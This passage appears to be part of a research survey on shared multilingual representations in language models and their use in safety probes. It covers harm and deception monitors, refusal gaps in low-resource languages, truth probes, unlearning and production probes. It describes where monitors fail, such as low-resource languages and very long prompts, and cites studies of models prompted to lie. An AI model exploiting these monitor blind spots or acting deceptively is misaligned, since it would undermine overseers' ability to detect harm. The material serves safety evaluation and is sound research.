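Perception might also solve Putnam's problem, because a photograph connects the state for "cat" to cats more directly than text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless consider images neither necessary nor sufficient for solving it. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for more. They are more interested in recent robot-control models, which learn from images, language and movements together. At least some of these models' states persist because they help an action succeed, much as in the frog.

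Current chat models therefore have a stronger claim to understanding than the octopus did. They typically have the causal history and the feedback, and many also take images. But much of the multilingual evidence comes from simpler systems. Multilingual BERT, XLM-R and the Goldfish models learned only from text, so they have the causal history and perhaps some selection during pretraining, but they had no images or feedback from raters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, is an exception.

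The question may also not have a single answer. One can divide grounding into a functional side (what a state does within the system), a social side (taking part in how a community uses words) and a causal side (links to the things themselves), each a matter of degree. Multilingual experiments are most informative about the functional side. They could show that a model does the same thing with "lungs" and "pulmones", but the social and causal sides depend on facts about training and use that can't be found by comparing hidden states.

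### Consistency as a test of understanding

One can also test for understanding from a model's answers alone, without examining its internal representations. The test of multisense consistency by Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes assumes that someone who understands a question should give the same answer however it is worded. They asked GPT-3.5 simple factual questions and then gave it tasks from four standard benchmarks, in five languages and in paraphrased form. The model produced the alternative versions itself, so if it translates a question and then answers the translation differently, its answers are inconsistent with its own translation of what the question means.

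GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent. Poor translation could explain this, so Ohmer and colleagues ran further tests. They concluded that the model's grasp of a task depended on the wording and the language. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but later studies found that newer models also fail to give facts in one language that they can give in another.

A high score would be harder to interpret, because a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions in two languages with 80% accuracy in each, and its errors in the two languages are independent. Both answers would be right in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of cases and both wrong in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so they would agree in 68%.

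| Errors in the two languages | Accuracy in each (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 68 |
| Identical | 80 | 100 |
| Independent | 95 | 90.5 |

Agreement of 68% would therefore be no evidence of shared meaning, and a model with 100% agreement can be less accurate than one with 90.5% agreement. Researchers should compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from the accuracies alone, just as they compare similarity scores with those for shuffled pairs.

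If a model makes the same error in two languages, that counts against the claim that its representations match the world. But it can support the claim that the model uses the same representation for both languages, especially if the error is peculiar to that model and not a myth that people repeat in both. The error doesn't count against grounding on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, since a grounded state can misrepresent. Perfect consistency across languages couldn't refute Putnam's argument, because swapping what "cat" and "cherry" refer to in every language changes none of the model's answers.

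Planting an error would make the test more informative. Researchers could train a model on English documents about an invented animal whose lungs fill when it breathes out, and then ask in Spanish what happens to its chest when it exhales. If the model answers that the chest expands, it can't have learned this from Spanish text and must have drawn the conclusion in Spanish from what it learned in English. That would be good evidence of a shared inferential role, although the word for the animal refers to nothing.

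## What do these findings mean for safety evaluations?

Developers can use a probe as a monitor, which reads hidden states while the model works and raises an alarm when they resemble the states for harmful requests, for example, or for lies. Evaluators often have a different task. They test a model mostly in English and have to infer how it will behave in other languages. Both depend on what a model's languages have in common, but they don't need the same claims:

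| Claim | Monitor trained in English, used in Swahili | Prediction of Swahili behaviour from English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Needed | Not needed, since a model may use information that a simple probe can't read |
| Shared | Needed along the directions the probe reads | Needed for whatever drives the behaviour |
| Causally used | Not needed, though it is a reason to expect the signal to last | Needed in both languages |
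| Matches the world | Needed only for the property the alarm is about | Needed only if the prediction is that answers will be true |
| Understanding | Not needed | Not needed |

With enough labelled Swahili data, developers could train a separate Swahili probe and wouldn't need a shared representation. Evaluators who test the model in Swahili don't need any of the five claims to be true.

### Refusing less while still registering harm

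Safety tests in English can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three chat models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text, but only 43.9% in the six with the least, such as Khmer and Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%). Zero in 75 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) found that models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque, but the differences were smaller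 than they had expected.

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered it without acting on it. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average states for harmful and harmless requests, then

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\|\mu_H-\mu_N\|}, \qquad s(x)=h(x)^\top v$$

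where $s(x)$ is the harmfulness score of request $x$. They measured its quality by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals in low-resource languages, so the models could still act on it.

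Scores were lower in low-resource languages, and AUROC doesn't detect this. Suppose harmful requests score between 3 and 5 in English and harmless ones between −1 and 1, and developers set the alarm threshold at 2. If every Swahili score is 4 points lower, harmful requests score between −1 and 1 and harmless ones between −5 and −3. AUROC is perfect in both languages, yet the alarm never goes off in Swahili. Lowering the Swahili threshold to −2 solves the problem. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

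### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The harmless requests in that study were clearly harmless, so a probe could have separated the two groups by topic or style. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared an easy test of this kind with a harder one. The hard test used XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones in wording. (A question about how to kill a computer process, for instance, contains a violent verb.) They trained probes only on English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. This table gives the AUROC for six of the ten languages:

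| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Balani and Panda conclude that not only the threshold but also the representation of harmfulness gets worse in low-resource languages. Their results do show that the easy test is too easy, and that a coarse distinction learned in English carries over to Amharic while a finer one doesn't. But they trained a separate probe for each test and read the two probes at different layers, so the table doesn't show a single monitor failing.

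Bad translation could partly explain the fall in AUROC. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely the letters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same score, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. This is useful evidence against bad translation as the cause, though the score can stay high when only the decisive word is mistranslated. Tokenization may also matter, since Qwen uses about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and about one for Mandarin. With only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of tokenization and scarce data.

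Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided raw machine translation. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected translated prompts and also rewrote them to fit local culture. For each language, the researchers computed the difference $r$ between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts, and asked how much of the English difference it contained:

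$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}}^\top r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{English}}^\top r_{\text{English}}}$$

At layer 16 of three models, this was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. Oppong and colleagues consider these results strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages.

A probe can still be useful when the retained share is small. If harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Twi, the share is 10%. But if Twi scores typically vary by only 0.2 within each group, a probe with the right threshold will hardly ever confuse the two groups.

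Negative shares are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, because they mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen, where Aziz and colleagues had found useful separation. The two groups used different prompts and, for Llama, quite different layers. One group also derived its direction from English alone, while the other used ten languages. The most likely explanation is that each direction partly reflects the particular prompts used to derive it. Running both directions on both sets of prompts would test this.

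Oppong and colleagues also report that literal and localised prompts gave very similar differences (cosine 0.95 to 0.996). They suggest that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to safety behaviour. However, they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which can make the differences look alike even if the prompts have little in common.

Results for refusal are also mixed. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that one direction influences refusal in many languages, but that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions from languages with weak safety behaviour didn't reliably influence refusal in any language. It also found that similar geometry didn't straightforwardly predict similar behaviour,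 which is another reason not to infer how a model uses its representations from how similar they are.

### Probes that learned the wording

Some probes have failed within English because they had learned the wording of their training data. Balani and Panda cite work by Schwarz in which a harm probe scored 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, but 0.590 to 0.690 when each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

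Selectivity doesn't rule out this problem, since a probe can be bad at random labels and still rely on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training a classifier on the words alone and giving it the same test as the probe, as a more direct baseline. Researchers trained one published truth probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements with "smaller". A wording-only classifier gets every answer wrong on this test, because the pairs of numbers that made the old statements true make the new ones false. The probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, so it had apparently learned much the same thing as the classifier. On Llama-2-70B, it was right 55% of the time.

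Comparing a probe with the same baseline can also support the probe. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, the baseline that used only wording was right 50% of the time, while the probes on the two models were right 96% and 99% of the time.

### Truth and lies in other languages

Only one of these studies used code-switched text. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) gave three models a passage and a question and trained probes to detect answers that the passage didn't support. Singh tested the probes on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, made by replacing up to about 40% of the content words in Hindi text with dictionary translations. Probes trained on Hindi reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on Hinglish, and probes trained on English reached 0.88 to 0.94. Singh concludes that the signal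 survives mixing well and suggests that the Hindi probes did better because the Hinglish text kept the Hindi grammar.

The advantage of the Hindi probes has a simpler explanation. Singh made every Hinglish item from a Hindi item, and the Hindi probes had trained on all the Hindi items, so they had already seen the same questions in almost the same words.

The labels are also doubtful. Singh counted an answer as unsupported if it shared too few words with a reference answer. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B answered 81.5% of the English questions correctly but only 3.3% of the Hindi ones, and Mistral-7B got fewer than 1% right in Hindi. Some of the Hindi answers marked unsupported may have been correct but written in English or in different Hindi words. If so, the probe could score well by detecting the form of the answer rather than its truth. Mistral had only 17 correct Hindi answers, so the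 scores are also very uncertain. A better test would use naturally mixed text, different questions for training and testing, and bilingual people to judge the answers.

The headline result for deception is even better. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer questions about capital cities either honestly or as part of a fictional game that required wrong answers. A probe trained on the English answers perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It still did so when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the game prompts.

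But a probe that detects a fictional game would do just as well. Nyoma acknowledges this problem for a similar test across subjects. In English, probes trained on the fictional game still worked fairly well on lies from a bluffing game (average AUROC 0.87 within the same kind of model), so they probably respond to more than the wording of the instructions. Nobody has yet trained a probe on one kind of lie in English and tested it on another kind in Chinese. Adding the direction to honest runs never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, so there is no evidence that the model uses the direction to lie.

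### Does a monitor need to detect meaning?

On one view, a safety monitor only needs a signal that correlates reliably enough with harm in whatever languages and situations people use the model, just as a smoke alarm is useful without representing fire. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which improves probes for malicious inputs, takes this view of its own result, describing it as a more transferable readout, "not a verified concept". Putnam's argument also favours this view, since changing what words refer to would not change when the monitor raises an alarm.

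A probe's reliability in new situations is harder to establish, because nobody can test them all. A probe for harmful requests that has only learned to detect violent verbs will fail when people ask how to kill a computer process. If a probe reads a state that changes with the harmfulness of a request, not its wording or language, and that affects whether the model refuses, we have better reason to trust it in an untested language. Such evidence doesn't replace measuring the probe's reliability.

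A probe that recognises only risky topics could still be a useful monitor if something else then judges the request. *The Entanglement Wall: Activation-Space Probes as Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators* (2026) distinguishes these two jobs and tests probes on pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in whether the requested action is harmful.

The opposing view is strongest for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't label their test cases without making claims about what a model believes and wants. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be reacting to the name, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff,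 by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. It is also unclear whether a model that plays a liar on instruction is deceiving anyone.

This objection seems right, and it applies to Nyoma's probe. "The model is deceiving the user" implies that some of the model's states are about the facts and others are about the user. A perfect score for separating role-play from plain questions doesn't show that the model has either kind of state. Harmfulness is easier, because experts can judge whether answering a request would help someone do harm without knowing what the model thinks. A harm monitor therefore needs only a reliable signal, but nobody can measure how reliable a deception monitor is without an account of what the model's states are about. Those states have to function as beliefs or goals in the model, but their content needn't be grounded in Harnad's sense.

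### When does a truth probe read a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal state as a belief, and leave aside questions of grounding and reference. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true for facts the model can be expected to know.
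- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent and shouldn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work across subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in deciding what to write.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to test and the least informative by itself. On any list of settled facts, the true statements are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A multilingual test can distinguish between these properties by including myths that are common in texts in one language and rare in texts in another.

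Translation is a kind of rewording, so coherence extends naturally to several languages. If $p(x)$ is the probability of truth that the probe reads for sentence $x$, and $t(x)$ is its translation, then ideally

$$p(x)\approx p(t(x)), \qquad p(x)+p(\text{not } x)\approx 1$$

Suppose a probe trained on English gave these invented readings:

| Statement | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada. | 0.95 | 0.90 |
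| Ottawa is not the capital of Canada. | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada. | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first and third rows look like evidence of a belief shared across both languages. The second shows that in Spanish the probe detects the association between Ottawa and capitals, not whether the sentence is true. Such a failure is plausible. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test data of an English truth probe, and its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

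A disagreement between languages is harder to interpret. If the probe classified the Ottawa sentence as true in English and false in Chinese, the probe might have failed in Chinese, or the model might treat the fact differently in the two languages. Llama-2, for instance, answered "Toronto" in Chinese. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the probe's outputs with the model's answers and with the outputs of a probe trained on Chinese.

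Herrmann and Levinstein define uniformity across subjects such as cities and numbers, and one can also require it across languages. A probe that needs a new threshold in each language could still meet this requirement if a rule sets each threshold in advance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that uniformity is limited even within one language. Asking the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probe learned, and a truth probe could do no better than chance when a statement required counting more than two items.

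To test whether a model uses an internal state, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that state. In a multilingual version, researchers would find the direction that separates true from false in English, make the change, and ask the question in Spanish.

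By these standards, Singh's results provide some evidence of accuracy, though the labels are doubtful, and no evidence of coherence or use. Even a probe that met all four standards would show only what a model takes to be true. Showing deception would also require evidence that the model was trying to make someone believe otherwise.

### Removing knowledge in one language

Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn private or dangerous information, then test in English whether it has. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) examined whether this also removes the information in other languages. The study used questions about fictional authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. Most methods failed to remove the facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning,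 even when the model's general abilities stayed intact.

The exception was UNLEARN, which finds the directions in the model's weights that are most specific to the unwanted facts and removes them. It worked better from English to other languages than the other way round, and less well for Hindi and Chinese. Applying it in several languages at once improved forgetting in a language that was left out. Unlearning in English also carried over better to Hindi written in the Latin alphabet than to Hindi in Devanagari.

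Lizzo and Heck found that removing the directions the languages share harmed all of them, while removing the directions specific to one language mainly affected that language. This is causal evidence, from a model's weights rather than its hidden states, that the languages share some knowledge. But Lizzo and Heck developed UNLEARN themselves, and their benchmark counts forgetting as successful when a statistical test fails to distinguish the model's outputs from a reference, which is weaker than showing that the facts are gone. A model can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it in a particular language. Claims that a model has unlearned something therefore need testing in every relevant language, including those in which nobody tried to remove it.

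### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind this. A probe reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read each request. The best results came from having the probe decide clear cases and pass the rest, about 8% of requests, to a language model.

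A probe can fail badly in conditions it wasn't trained for. In one study, a simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A redesigned probe missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones, and it raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. The study's nine test conditions did not include a change of language, so these figures may not hold for Hindi or Hausa.

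Anthropic has tried a similar combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the errors of a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. This independence makes combining them worthwhile.

Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal data in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. They trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. According to Goodfire, the best probes for real, non-English and noisy messages used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into recognisable features. However, Japanese is a high-resource language, and names and addresses are easier to define than harm or deception.

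### What rare harm does to a good score

Harmful messages are rare, so even a probe that wrongly flags only a small share of harmless messages raises more false alarms than correct ones. In a hypothetical example, a probe screens 100,000 messages in each of two languages, and one in every 1,000 is harmful. In the first language, the probe catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the second, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%.

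| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.7% | 1.4% |

If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these probes have AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.94. Both values are high, but the second probe would catch only about 44% of harmful messages if its threshold were raised until false alarms fell to 1%. This is why *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) emphasises the share of harmful cases a probe catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

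A second check helps a lot. Suppose a language model reviews every alarm, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the correct ones. Then about 90% of the remaining alarms are correct in the first language and 56% in the second. The model also has to read nearly five times as many messages in the second language. These figures assume that it reviews both languages equally well, which is generous.

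A monitor should also catch something that the model's own behaviour doesn't reveal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that monitors of hidden states offered no advantage at the same false-alarm rate. They may be more useful in languages where models rarely refuse, but that would need testing.

### What a multilingual safety claim should report

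A developer who claims that a probe works across languages should report:

- Results for each language and script separately, and for naturally mixed text, with the number of examples and the uncertainty. It takes about 300 harmless messages without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.
- Who wrote the test prompts in each language, and whether native speakers checked any translations.
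- The share of harmful cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, with a threshold chosen before the test, and whether choosing it required examples in that language.
- Performance on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in each language, next to a classifier that sees only the words.
- The expected share of correct alarms at a realistic rate of harm, and how the probe compares with the model's own refusals and with a separate classifier.
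- The exact model version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that harm probes still ranked prompts about equally well on later versions of a model, but that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another.

A claim about how a model will behave also needs behavioural tests in a sample of the other languages. Marinov and colleagues suggest that the overlap between related languages may let interventions in one affect another, so the sample should include several language families. Anyone who calls the detected property "deception" should explain how they know the model had access to the truth, what it was trying to achieve, and why role-play can't account for the result.
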